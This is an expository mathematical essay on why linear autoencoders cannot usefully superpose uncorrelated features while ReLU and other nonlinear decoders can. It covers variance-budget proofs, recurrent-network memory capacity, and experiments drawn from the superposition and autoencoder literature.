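Sparsity affects a feature's rank through its variance. Suppose a feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is p/3 − p²/4, which is close to p/3 when p is small. If a feature has importance 1 and is active on 1% of inputs, the product of its importance and variance is about 0.0033. For a feature with a tenth of that importance that is active on half of inputs, the product is about 0.0104, so a linear model with room for only one of them keeps the second. Rarity makes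 a feature less worth storing in a linear model without making it any easier to store.

### A fixed total of explained variance

The eigenvalue argument identifies the best solution but doesn't make clear what goes wrong when features share dimensions. This is easier to see by looking at the variance explained, R², for each feature separately.

Take any encoder of rank m, and let Rᵢ² be the variance explained by the best linear readout of feature i. Dividing a feature by its standard deviation, and multiplying its column of W by the same number, leaves the hidden values and every R² unchanged. It is therefore enough to consider features of variance 1. For these, the regression formula for the best decoder makes the whole map equal to

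P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W,

which is the orthogonal projector onto the space spanned by the rows of W. The mean squared error of feature i is the squared length of row i of I − P. Because I − P is also an orthogonal projector, that squared length equals its i-th diagonal entry, 1 − Pᵢᵢ. So Rᵢ² = Pᵢᵢ, and since the diagonal entries of a projector of rank m add up to m,

R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² = m.

This holds for every encoder of rank m, however its feature directions overlap. The weighted loss is

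I₁σ₁²(1 − R₁²) + I₂σ₂²(1 − R₂²) + … + Iₙσₙ²(1 − Rₙ²),

so the encoder affects the loss only through the way the features split the total of m. No feature can have more than 1. Moving 0.1 of R² from one feature to another changes the loss by 0.1 times the difference between their products Iᵢσᵢ². The loss is lowest when the m most valuable features have an R² of 1 and all the others have 0. This is the trade-off between benefit and interference that Elhage and colleagues described.

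*Toy Models of Superposition* also measures what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, by dividing the squared length of wᵢ by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature directions, including wᵢ itself, onto the line through wᵢ. Two features with equal lengths and opposite directions, called an antipodal pair, occupy half a dimension each, and three in a triangle occupy two thirds each. If the features have equal variance and WᵀW is a projector, the denominator is 1 and the fraction equals Pᵢᵢ, which is Rᵢ². In an optimal linear model of this kind, a feature that occupies half a dimension therefore has half of its variance explained.

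A ReLU breaks this link. Shi and colleagues analyze an antipodal pair of independent features, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout has an R² of 1/2 for each feature, however sparse they are. A ReLU readout has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become sparser. The encoder is the same in both cases, so the extra accuracy comes from the decoder.

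The fixed total also limits how many features a linear readout can recover. If a feature counts as recovered when its R² is at least 1 − ε, at most m/(1 − ε) uncorrelated features can qualify, which can be slightly more than m. For example, eleven features of equal variance can share ten dimensions so that each has an R² of 10/11, or about 0.91. At ε = 0.1, all eleven count as recovered. Their directions overlap, so they meet Prieto and colleagues' definition of linear superposition even though the features are uncorrelated. But if the features are equally important, the total loss is the same as when ten are reproduced exactly and the eleventh is dropped. To guarantee that no more than m features count as recovered, ε must be below 1/(m + 1).

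### Linear and ReLU models on the same data

Elhage and colleagues compared their two tied-weight models, one linear and one with a ReLU after the decoder, on n = 20 features with m = 5 hidden dimensions. Each feature was independently 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Feature i had importance 0.7ⁱ.

All the features had the same p, so making them sparser multiplied every variance by the same factor and left the ranking unchanged. The theory therefore predicts that the linear model keeps the first five features at any sparsity, as it did in the experiment. These five account for 83 percent of the importance-weighted variance, so the linear model's loss is 17 percent of what it would be if it stored nothing.

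On dense data, with p = 1, the ReLU model found the same solution. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five of them, along directions that were not perpendicular. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones gradually followed. The model first arranged features in antipodal pairs, then in other shapes as it represented more of them. The results were similar in a larger version with n = 80, m = 20 and importances of 0.9ⁱ. The linear optimum for that version keeps 20 features, which account for 88 percent of the weighted variance.

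The ReLU model could have copied the linear solution at every sparsity level. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the configuration, in which the first m features pass through unchanged with a bias of 0 and every other output is a constant. Because features are never negative, the ReLU has no effect on the m features that pass through, and the constants can be the averages of the dropped features. The loss then equals that of the best linear model. When a well-trained ReLU model settles on a different solution, it does so because sharing dimensions lowers its loss.

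Elhage and colleagues note that the linear solution doesn't depend on sparsity "if optimized well enough". Two aspects of the setup make this harder in practice. At p = 0.001 each feature has about 250 times less variance than at p = 1, so the gradients are about 250 times smaller, and plain gradient descent with the same step size is correspondingly slower. The features on either side of the cut-off are also close in value, particularly in the larger version, where the twenty-first is worth 90 percent as much as the twentieth, so swapping one for the other barely raises the loss. A linear model that stops training early may therefore still mix features near the cut-off, and this overlap is a sign of incomplete training.

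How much a nonlinearity can reduce the loss depends on which nonlinearity is used. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied tied-weight models without a bias, for independent features with equal importance and symmetric distributions. They measured the gain as the reduction in loss compared with storing nothing. A linear model's gain is at most m times the variance of one feature, so at a given sparsity it grows only in proportion to m. If the decoder cubes its outputs, the best gain grows in proportion to m³ when there are more than m³ features and p is below roughly 1/m³.

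### Equal features produce a tie

Every feature in the experiment had a different importance. The claim that linear models never superpose features is hardest to defend when all features are equally valuable, because splitting the total of m evenly is then just as good as concentrating it.

For example, a linear model with two hidden dimensions might receive three uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 and importance 1. Dropping one feature gives a total mean squared error of 1. If the model instead stores all three in the triangle from the first section, with arrows of length 1, each readout contains its feature at full strength plus −1/2 times each of the other two. This interference adds 1/4 + 1/4 to each feature's mean squared error, for a total of 1.5 across the three features.

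Sharing is worse here only because the arrows have length 1, which a linear model doesn't require. If training shrinks them to √(2/3), or about 0.82, each readout contains 2/3 of the feature itself and −1/3 times each of the others. The mean squared error of each feature is then 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3, and the total is 1, the same as for dropping a feature. Shrinking the arrows loses some signal but reduces the interference by more. Each feature has an R² of 2/3, and the three add up to 2, as they must.

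A formula from Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner covers both lengths. For features of variance 1, the gain of a tied linear model is the sum of 2μ − μ² over the eigenvalues μ of WᵀW. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 only at μ = 1. The triangle with arrows of length 1 has two eigenvalues of 1.5, each contributing 0.75, so the total gain is 1.5 out of a variance of 3 and the loss is 1.5. The shorter arrows have two eigenvalues of 1 and gain 2, the maximum for two dimensions. Any projector of rank 2 achieves this gain, which is why so many different solutions tie.

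Using unit-length feature vectors makes overlap look worse than it is, and more so as the number of features grows. Shi and colleagues show that, with such vectors, a tied linear readout of n features in m dimensions has a loss of at least n(n − m)/m, whereas the best linear model has a loss of n − m. For five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, these losses are 7.5 and 3. The pentagon is even worse than storing nothing, which has a loss of 5. Unit-length vectors make sense with a ReLU, which can remove negative interference without shrinking the signal, but a linear model has to shrink both together.

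For three features in two dimensions, there is a simple way to compare all the possible arrangements. An encoder of rank 2 ignores exactly one direction in the three-dimensional feature space. Call it q, with length 1. For features of variance 1, the best decoder leaves feature i with a mean squared error of qᵢ², so the weighted loss is

I₁q₁² + I₂q₂² + I₃q₃².

Elhage and colleagues use the ignored direction in the same way to label arrangements. Dropping the third feature means ignoring (0, 0, 1), and the triangle ignores (1, 1, 1)/√3. With equal importances the loss is always 1, because the entries of q², being those of a unit vector, add up to 1. Reducing the importance of the third feature to 0.5 breaks the tie:

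| Arrangement | Ignored direction | Loss with importances 1, 1, 1 | Loss with importances 1, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third feature dropped | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second and third opposite | (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Triangle | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| First and second opposite | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1 | 1 |
| First feature dropped | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Each of these losses assumes the best possible decoder, so untying the weights wouldn't lower the triangle's loss. The triangle has a lower loss than dropping the first feature, but every arrangement that shares dimensions has a higher loss than dropping the least important feature.

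Training experiments also show the tie. In a LessWrong post about why mean squared error is a poor choice for toy models of superposition, Linda and Phil trained linear autoencoders with two hidden dimensions, no bias, and three, four or five features, exactly one of which was active on each input. They trained each version five times. Under squared error, the feature directions followed no clear pattern, and some nearly coincided. Linda and Phil calculated that the triangle has exactly the same loss as dropping a feature, and that the same is true of a tetrahedron for four features in three dimensions. From this they conjectured that, with one active feature, every encoder that uses all its hidden dimensions has the same loss when paired with its best decoder.

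The trace formula proves the conjecture. If exactly one of n features is active, with value 1, and each is equally likely, the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix divided by n. All directions are then equivalent, so every encoder of rank m, paired with its best decoder, has a loss of 1 − m/n.

Linda and Phil suspected that the tie breaks when more features are active, and the formula confirms this. With two of five features active, the average of xxᵀ has an eigenvalue of 0.8 along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and 0.3 in every perpendicular direction. The best encoders must therefore keep the sum of all five features. That sum is always 2, so one of the two dimensions merely replaces the missing bias.

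When features are uncorrelated, a linear model never does better by sharing dimensions than by keeping the top m features. Sharing is strictly worse if the m-th and (m+1)-th largest products of importance and variance differ. In that case, the loss is lowest only when the top m features each have an R² of 1. The other features then have an R² of 0, and their columns in W must be zero. When the features are equal, the shortened triangle is also optimal. Elhage and colleagues wrote in a footnote that "superposition is never optimal in a linear model", which is too strong if taken literally.

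When all the features are equal, a trained linear model is unlikely to end up with dedicated dimensions, because only a few of its many equally good solutions have them. Elhage and colleagues saw this in a ReLU model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. On dense data, where the model behaves like a linear one, it represented the features along arbitrary directions. In a linear model of that size, the average R² at any optimum is 30/400, or 0.075. If R² is roughly equal across the features, almost all of them overlap and the model reconstructs none of them well.

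### What the argument assumes

The total R² is fixed at m only if the path from the bottleneck to the output is linear. With a ReLU at the output, the antipodal pair at p = 0.05 reaches a total R² of about 1.9 in one dimension.

The argument also assumes that the loss is the squared error summed over all features, including the inactive ones. Because the error is squared, the loss depends on the data only through its covariance matrix. An error raised to the fourth power would also depend on higher moments, so sparse and dense features with the same variance would no longer be interchangeable. A loss that excluded errors on inactive features would omit much of the interference that sharing causes.

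Finally, the features have to be uncorrelated. In the earlier example with correlation 0.6, the two features reach a combined R² of 1.6 in one dimension, even though the model is fully linear and the loss is plain squared error.

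## Why a linear readout cannot filter interference

The fixed total of m limits what a linear model can store, but it doesn't show where cleaning up the readouts would fail. A linear decoder cannot calculate the interference and subtract it, even though the weights fix every overlap between feature directions in advance.

### Signal and interference

The inner product of the hidden vector h with the direction of feature i is

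wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other features and ‖wᵢ‖² is the squared length of wᵢ. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Prieto and colleagues write every output of a tied-weight autoencoder this way, with a bias and possibly a nonlinearity applied to the total. For the triangle with arrows of length 1, the three readouts are

r₁ = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

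r₂ = x₂ − ½x₁ − ½x₃

r₃ = x₃ − ½x₁ − ½x₂

A value of r₁ = ½ could mean that x₁ is ½ and the other features are zero, or that x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Filtering would have to keep x₁'s contribution to r₁ and remove the rest.

Rescaling can't do this because it multiplies both parts by the same number. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies its capacity, and write it as

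Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum now includes feature i itself. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, it is the share of the readout's variance that comes from the signal, or equivalently the squared correlation between the feature and its readout. In the triangle it stays at 2/3 if all the arrows become longer or shorter. Shrinking them to 0.82 lowered the squared error in the previous section because it gave the readouts a better scale, but it didn't make them any cleaner.

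The scaling factor can even depend on the input. Many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales each hidden vector to a fixed length. RMSNorm is nonlinear, but on any one input it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor. It therefore leaves their ratio unchanged, as Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*.

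Subtraction looks more promising. The interference in r₁ is −½x₂ − ½x₃, and r₂ and r₃ are estimates of x₂ and x₃, so one could subtract −½r₂ − ½r₃ from r₁. But the three arrows add up to zero, and so do the three readouts. The result is

r₁ + ½(r₂ + r₃) = r₁ − ½r₁ = ½r₁,

which is the original mixture at half the size. The estimates of the interference contain interference of their own, and in this case it cancels exactly as much signal as it removes noise. Repeating the correction halves the readout again.

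More generally, a weighted sum of readouts is itself a readout of the same m numbers:

a₁(w₁·h) + … + aₙ(wₙ·h) = (a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)·h.

Every linear correction therefore replaces wᵢ with another vector v. To recover feature i exactly, v must satisfy v·wᵢ = 1 and be perpendicular to every other feature direction. Such a vector exists only if wᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other directions. In the triangle, w₂ and w₃ span the plane, so the only vector perpendicular to both is the zero vector, which also removes the signal from feature 1.

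With enough dimensions, a linear decoder can cancel interference completely, as it did in the earlier example with two features in two dimensions and a 45-degree angle between their directions. But if more than m features have nonzero directions, at most m − 1 of them can be isolated, because isolating m features would use up all m dimensions and any further direction would interfere with at least one of them.

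Adding linear layers after the bottleneck doesn't filter interference either, because their weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix. Even a thousand linear units after a two-dimensional bottleneck produce only weighted sums of the same two numbers.

### The variance budget

Even if exact isolation is relaxed to allow some interference in every readout, a linear encoder cannot make many features fairly easy to estimate. The previous section showed that the R² values of uncorrelated features add up to m for linear encoders. A similar limit holds for any encoder, as long as the readout is linear.

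To prove it, we shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call the results z₁, …, zₙ. This does not change any R². Because the features are uncorrelated, the average of zᵢzⱼ is 0 whenever i and j differ.

The m hidden numbers can be any functions of the input with finite variance. Subtracting their means and combining them linearly gives new numbers g₁, …, gᵣ that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Here r is at most m, and it is smaller if some hidden numbers are weighted sums of others. A linear readout can compute anything from the g's and a constant that it can compute from the hidden numbers.

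Now take any one of the g's, call it g, and let cᵢ be the average of g·zᵢ, which is the correlation between them. Expanding the square gives

average of (g − c₁z₁ − … − cₙzₙ)² = 1 − (c₁² + … + cₙ²).

The left side can't be negative, so the squared correlations between g and all the features add up to at most 1. This is the statistical version of Bessel's inequality. In the geometric version, the squared lengths of a vector's projections onto perpendicular axes add up to at most the vector's squared length.

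The best linear estimate of a feature from the g's has an R² equal to the sum of its squared correlations with them. Adding these up over all the features counts each pair of a feature and a g once. Each g contributes at most 1, and there are at most m of them, so

R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ m.

The proof never asks how the hidden numbers came about. A deep network, a lookup table or a random process could have produced them.

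The limit applies even when the hidden vector contains enough information to recover every feature exactly. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent binary features with the same probability of being 1, and a single hidden number stores them as h = x₁ + 2x₂. This number takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, one for each combination, so a lookup table can recover both features exactly. The best linear readouts have an R² of 1/5 for x₁ and 4/5 for x₂, which add up to 1, the limit for one hidden number. The R² for x₂ is four times as large because x₂ contributes four times as much variance to h.

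With a nonlinear encoder, the fractions of variance explained for the features can add up to less than the limit of 1 per hidden number. Suppose two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, and a single hidden number h is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout of h explains a third of each feature's variance, for a total of 2/3. A linear readout of h can also explain a third of the variance of the product (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which is uncorrelated with both features. The proof of the limit holds for any list of uncorrelated quantities, so this product can be added to the list, which brings the total to exactly 1. A nonlinearity before a linear readout can change which quantities are explained, but it can't raise the limit per hidden number.

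Scherlis and colleagues use a version of this budget to study superposition. Each of their capacities is the squared correlation achieved by a particular linear readout, the inner product with wᵢ. This readout can't do better than the best linear readout, so the capacities add up to at most m. Five features in a regular pentagon each have a capacity of 0.4, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions.

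The results in this section concern squared error averaged over inputs. Theorems about how many features a readout can recover within a fixed tolerance give different counts.

### The same limit in recurrent networks

Researchers studying memory in recurrent networks found this bound long before the work on superposition. In reservoir computing, a recurrent network with fixed, usually random, weights processes a stream of inputs, and only a linear readout of its current state is trained. If the inputs are independent random numbers, the inputs from one step ago, two steps ago and so on are infinitely many uncorrelated features. In 2001, Jaeger measured how much of this past the state retains by defining memory capacity as the sum, over all delays, of the squared correlation between the delayed input and its best linear readout. Tiňo and Rodan (2012), in *Short Term Memory Quantifications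 in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems*, credit Jaeger with proving that this sum can't exceed the number of recurrent units in any network.

The parallel with autoencoders is closest when the network is linear. Suppose that at each step a matrix A multiplies the state, and the new input then enters along a vector c. The input from k steps ago is now stored along the direction Aᵏc. If W is the matrix with all these directions as its columns, Tiňo and Rodan's formula for the variance explained at delay k is

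wₖᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wₖ,

which is the diagonal entry of the projector P from the previous section. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, proved that under mild conditions the total equals the rank of the matrix whose columns are c, Ac and so on. Researchers had long assumed this without a rigorous proof.

Jaeger's *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* (2002) shows how networks of 400 units divide their memory capacity among past inputs. A random linear network should have a capacity of 400, but it measured only about 120 because rounding errors accumulated over long delays. A linear network whose weight matrix was close to a rotation came near 400. Rescaled so that old inputs faded very slowly, that network retained traces of inputs from well over 400 steps back. Its total capacity was still close to 400, and the readout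 of even the most recent past input explained only about half of that input's variance. This is the recurrent counterpart of many features sharing a few dimensions.

Replacing the random network's linear units with tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, lowered its memory capacity further. Jaeger reports that memory capacity generally falls as networks become more nonlinear. This may follow from Bessel's inequality, because the part of a unit's state that isn't a weighted sum of past inputs uses up variance without helping a linear readout recover any of those inputs.

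Gonon and colleagues also proved that, for nonlinear networks with correlated inputs, the total R² is at most the number of units times the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. In the two-feature example with correlation 0.6, that eigenvalue is 1.6, so one dimension allows a total R² of at most 1.6. Projecting the inputs onto the diagonal reaches this bound.

For uncorrelated inputs, exceeding the limit set by the number of units requires a nonlinear readout. In *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010) showed that linear networks can hold more past inputs than they have neurons if the inputs are sparse. Compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from a small number of weighted sums, typically by searching for the signal with the smallest total absolute value that is consistent with them. This search is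 nonlinear, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The encoder can stay linear, but the gain depends on its weights. In their analysis, a class of orthogonal recurrent networks achieved it, while generic recurrent networks and feedforward networks didn't.

### What one threshold changes

A ReLU is much simpler than compressed sensing, but it is enough to break the limit, as the antipodal pair in the previous section showed. Comparing losses input by input shows where the gain comes from. The pair's two independent features share a one-dimensional bottleneck. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p).

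A linear model can keep the first feature exactly and output the constant p for the second, which costs p(1 − p). Or it can store the features as opposites, with h = x₁ − x₂. The best linear estimates are then

x̂₁ = p + ½h and x̂₂ = p − ½h.

Each has a mean squared error of ½p(1 − p), so the total cost is p(1 − p) again.

A ReLU decoder can use the same h to output ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It makes no error unless both features are active. Then they cancel, so h is 0 and the decoder outputs 0 for both, for a squared error of 2. Both are active with probability p², so the average loss is 2p². The following table compares the two decoders at p = 0.05.

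| Active features | Probability | h | Linear estimates | Squared error | ReLU outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.005 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 0.55, −0.45 | 0.405 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | −0.45, 0.55 | 0.405 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 1.805 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Average loss | | | | 0.0475 | | 0.005 |

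The linear decoder does slightly better than the ReLU decoder when both features are active, but such inputs are rare. Most of its loss comes from inputs with one active feature, where it underestimates that feature and gives the inactive one a negative value. The ReLU decoder reconstructs these inputs exactly, and its average loss is less than a ninth of the linear decoder's.

As h rises from −1 to 0 and then to 1, a good estimate of x₁ should stay at 0 over the first step and rise by 1 over the second. A linear estimate has the same slope everywhere, so it rises by ½ in each step. The ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones, so it can discard the −1 that x₂ causes and still pass on the +1 that x₁ causes. Elhage and colleagues note that negative interference adds no loss for a ReLU when only one feature is active, and that a negative bias lets it discard small positive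 interference too.

As p grows, the features cancel more often. The two losses are equal when 2p² = p(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3, and beyond that this ReLU arrangement is worse than dropping a feature. (Adjusting the length of the arrows and the bias moves the crossover to p = ½.)

The pair's total R² of about 1.9 at p = 0.05 doesn't contradict Bessel's inequality. The ReLU decoder turns the single number h into its positive and negative parts, and neither is a multiple of the other. A linear readout of both parts can therefore reach a total R² of up to 2, while a linear readout of h alone can reach at most 1.

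Unequal importances show how much the threshold is worth. If the features have importances I₁ and I₂, with the second less important, dropping it costs I₂p(1 − p), while storing both as opposites costs (I₁ + I₂)p². Storing both is better when

I₂/I₁ > p/(1 − 2p).

At p = 0.05 the right side is about 0.056, so the second feature is worth storing even if it matters only 6 percent as much as the first. A linear model would drop the second feature however sparse the features are.

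Elhage and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with features spread evenly between 0 and 1 when active. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. For each combination they trained ten ReLU models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The models either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first or gave it the whole dimension. They also compared the exact losses of the corresponding encoders, W = (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). In both the trained models and the calculation, the best weights jump from one arrangement to another at sharp boundaries.

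For binary features, a decoder can go further and output 1 when a readout exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. According to Vompa, the active features can be recovered if some threshold lies above the readouts of all the inactive features and below those of all the active ones. In the triangle, a threshold of ¼ separates the two groups when one or two features are active and fails only when all three are. The average loss is 3p³, or about 0.0004 at p = 0.05. The best linear model of three such features in two dimensions has a loss of p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at the same p.

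A nonlinearity can make sharing worthwhile without a threshold. Scherlis and colleagues studied a model that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features using neurons that square their inputs. With one neuron, two independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, and the target x₁² + x₂², the neuron can respond to x₁ alone or to both features. Let K be the average of xᵢ⁴. Their formula gives a loss of K − 1 for ignoring x₂ and 4(K − 1)/(K + 1) for the best shared arrangement.

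For Gaussian features, K is 3 and both options give a loss of 2. For the sparse features of the previous section, which were 0 on 99 percent of inputs and otherwise 10 or −10, K is 100. Ignoring one of them gives a loss of 99, while sharing gives about 3.9. This is because the interference takes the form of the product x₁x₂, whose variance is 1 however sparse the features are, while the variance of the ignored x₂² grows with K.

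## Why the nonlinearity must come after the bottleneck

In the antipodal pair, the ReLU acted on the two readouts, after the bottleneck. Applying it to the hidden unit instead removes the benefit. Suppose h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with a linear decoder and p = 0.05 as before. Then h is 1 when only the first feature is active and 0 otherwise, so it holds almost no information about the second feature. The best linear decoder has an average loss of 0.0499, which is slightly worse than the best linear model's 0.0475 and about ten times the 0.005 achieved with the ReLU on the readouts.

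### The bound holds for every encoder

Let the encoder be any function g that turns an input into m numbers, and keep the decoder linear:

x̂ = Vg(x) + b.

Whatever g is, every reconstruction lies in the same flat slice of at most m dimensions. The earlier proof that the principal subspace is the best such slice does not assume that the encoder is linear, so the error of principal component analysis (PCA), λₘ₊₁ + … + λₙ, is a lower bound for every encoder. If the columns of V are linearly independent, the only encoder that always picks the nearest point in the slice is linear plus a constant, so a nonlinear encoder cannot reduce the error further.

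Roweis and Brody (1999) state in *Linear Heteroencoders* that, in networks of any depth, nonlinear layers before the bottleneck don't change the optimal map if all layers after it are linear.

Bourlard and Kamp reached this result in 1988 by counting ranks. If H is the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors for all N training inputs, it has m rows, so VH has rank at most m however the network computed H. The singular value decomposition of the data then gives the best VH. Bourlard and Kamp still had to determine whether a hidden layer of sigmoid units could produce the H that this solution needs. Sigmoid units compute 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and can only output numbers between 0 and 1, whereas positions along a principal component can have any size.

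Small encoder weights solve the problem. Near zero, the sigmoid is almost a straight line:

1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) ≈ 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48.

Let t be the position of an input along a principal component, and let a sigmoid hidden unit receive εt, where ε is small. The decoder multiplies the unit's output by 4/ε, and its bias removes the constant, which gives about t − ε²t³/12. For t = 2, the error is about 0.007 at ε = 0.1 and 0.00007 at ε = 0.01. A sigmoid autoencoder can therefore get arbitrarily close to the PCA error by behaving like a linear one. The same method works for any activation function that is smooth at zero and has a nonzero slope there.

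This solution needs small encoder weights and large decoder weights, which tied weights don't allow. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) found that sigmoidal autoencoders with tied weights fail to learn, and that ReLU autoencoders need trained biases. Shrinking a ReLU's input doesn't remove the kink at zero, but a large positive bias keeps the input positive, where the ReLU is linear.

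With separate weights, a sigmoidal network with 1,000 inputs and three hidden units learned the principal components one after another. Its error fell in steps, levelling off first at the PCA error for one component and then at the PCA error for two.

### Tests on speech and handwritten digits

Bourlard and Kamp used only 60 speech vectors with 16 numbers each. They initialized a network of five sigmoid units with weights from the singular value decomposition, and training could not reduce the error further. When they started from random weights, training always stopped at local minima with higher errors. The nonlinearity did not improve accuracy, and it introduced bad local minima that linear autoencoders with separate weights don't have.

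In *Autoencoders reloaded*, Bourlard and Kabil (2022) repeated the test on MNIST digits (784 pixels, 50 hidden units) and on recordings of meetings (351 inputs, 250 hidden units). They also trained a small classifier on the hidden values to recognise digits in the first case and speech sounds in the second.

| Model | MNIST error | Digit accuracy | Speech error | Speech sound accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
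| PCA | 9.14 | 98% | 0.0015 | 57% |
| Linear autoencoder, default start | 9.01 | 98% | 0.005 | 56% |
| Sigmoid autoencoder, PCA start | 9.11 | 97% | 0.05 | 55% |
| Sigmoid autoencoder, default start | 9.11 | 97% | 0.05 | 55% |

Bourlard and Kabil consider the differences in MNIST error insignificant. No autoencoder with a linear decoder can have a lower error than PCA on the training data, so the error of 9.01 probably reflects how it was measured, for example on held-out images.

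On speech, the sigmoid networks had more than thirty times the error of PCA, even when they started from the principal components. The small-weights argument shows that a good solution exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The starting point used the components as both encoder and decoder weights, so it didn't put the sigmoids in their linear range. Training also penalized large weights, although the solution needs large decoder weights. Either could account for part of the gap.

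### Better features with a higher error

*Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA* calls the equivalence a common misperception. It argues that autoencoders with nonlinear hidden units behave differently from linear methods and can outperform them at classification and extracting latent variables. This is compatible with the bound, which applies only to squared reconstruction error.

The data of Conde Mendes and colleagues, which have one direction that covariance does not reveal, show how both can be true. Each input is Gaussian noise plus an amount a along a direction u, which PCA finds, and an amount c along a perpendicular direction v, which PCA misses. In their main example, a is a standard Gaussian variable, and c is √2 if |a| is greater than about 0.67 and −√2 otherwise. Rescaling the data along v makes the variance in that direction 1, the same as in every other direction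 except u, where it is 2.

The autoencoder has one hidden unit and tied weights, x̂ = wσ(w·x), where σ is the activation function. Suppose σ is a ReLU, w has length 1, and z = w·x. The squared error is |x|² − z² when z is positive and |x|² when z is negative. The best w therefore maximizes the average of σ(z)² over the data.

If w points along u, this contribution is 1, half of the variance. Tilting w slightly towards v adds to z a small multiple of the position along v, which tends to be positive when a is far from zero and negative when a is close to zero. Large positive values of z therefore grow, and small ones shrink. The benefit is proportional to the angle of the tilt, whereas the lost variance is proportional to its square, so some tilt always helps. For a linear unit, negative values of z count too, and the same tilt moves large negative values towards zero, which cancels the benefit.

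Even after finding v, the ReLU unit has a higher error than PCA. The linear unit lowers the squared error by 2. A ReLU unit pointing along u lowers it by only 1, and the tilt recovers only part of the difference.

Their analysis predicts that sigmoid units, like ReLU units, can find v in data like these, but that tanh units can't. Because tanh is an odd function, its positive and negative halves cancel as they do for a linear unit. If c is instead uncorrelated with a² but correlated with a³, tanh finds v and ReLU doesn't.

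The learned features were tested by labelling each input with the sign of its position along v and predicting that label from the sign of w·x. The linear autoencoder predicted no better than chance, and the ReLU autoencoder did substantially better. The ReLU autoencoder had a higher test error than one using ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, but it classified better once there were enough samples.

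Someone who chose among these networks by reconstruction error would pick the one that misses v entirely. With a linear decoder, a nonlinear encoder can improve the features but cannot reduce reconstruction error. The linear autoencoder does have the advantage of needing fewer samples to find u. The analysis covers only a single hidden unit, so it does not show how wider networks would divide u and v among their units.

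### What changes after the readout

Now apply the nonlinearity to each output separately, after the linear readout:

x̂ = f(Vh + b).

The readouts Vh + b still lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, but the outputs f(Vh + b) need not. In the antipodal pair, the readouts (h, −h) lie on a line, which the ReLU bends into two perpendicular half-lines, one along each feature's axis. The rank argument fails for the same reason. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the readouts (1, −1) and (−1, 1) form a matrix of rank 1, but the ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which form a matrix of rank 2.

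The proof by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner shows that the rank limit rises from m to m³ when the decoder cubes its readouts. Multiplying out (wᵢ·h)³ gives a weighted sum of products of three hidden values, such as h₁h₁h₂. There are m³ of these products if different orders count separately, so the cubed readout of m numbers is a linear readout of m³ numbers.

They also prove a ceiling on the reduction in loss. If the nonzero feature values are Gaussian, for example, the reduction is at most a constant times m. The proof uses only the fact that the decoder receives m weighted sums of the features, so the ceiling applies to any decoder. Perpendicular feature directions achieve a reduction proportional to pm, so for such features superposition can improve on them by at most a factor of order 1/p, which leaves little to gain when the data are dense.

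A nonlinear decoder isn't always enough. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, trained networks with a one-unit bottleneck on 100 points from a circle of radius 0.8. The total squared error was 27.8 for PCA and 26.4 for a network whose only hidden layer was a single sigmoid unit. The network did slightly better than PCA because its sigmoid outputs bent the line of reconstructions a little. Adding a layer of four sigmoid units on each side of the bottleneck reduced the error to 0.348.

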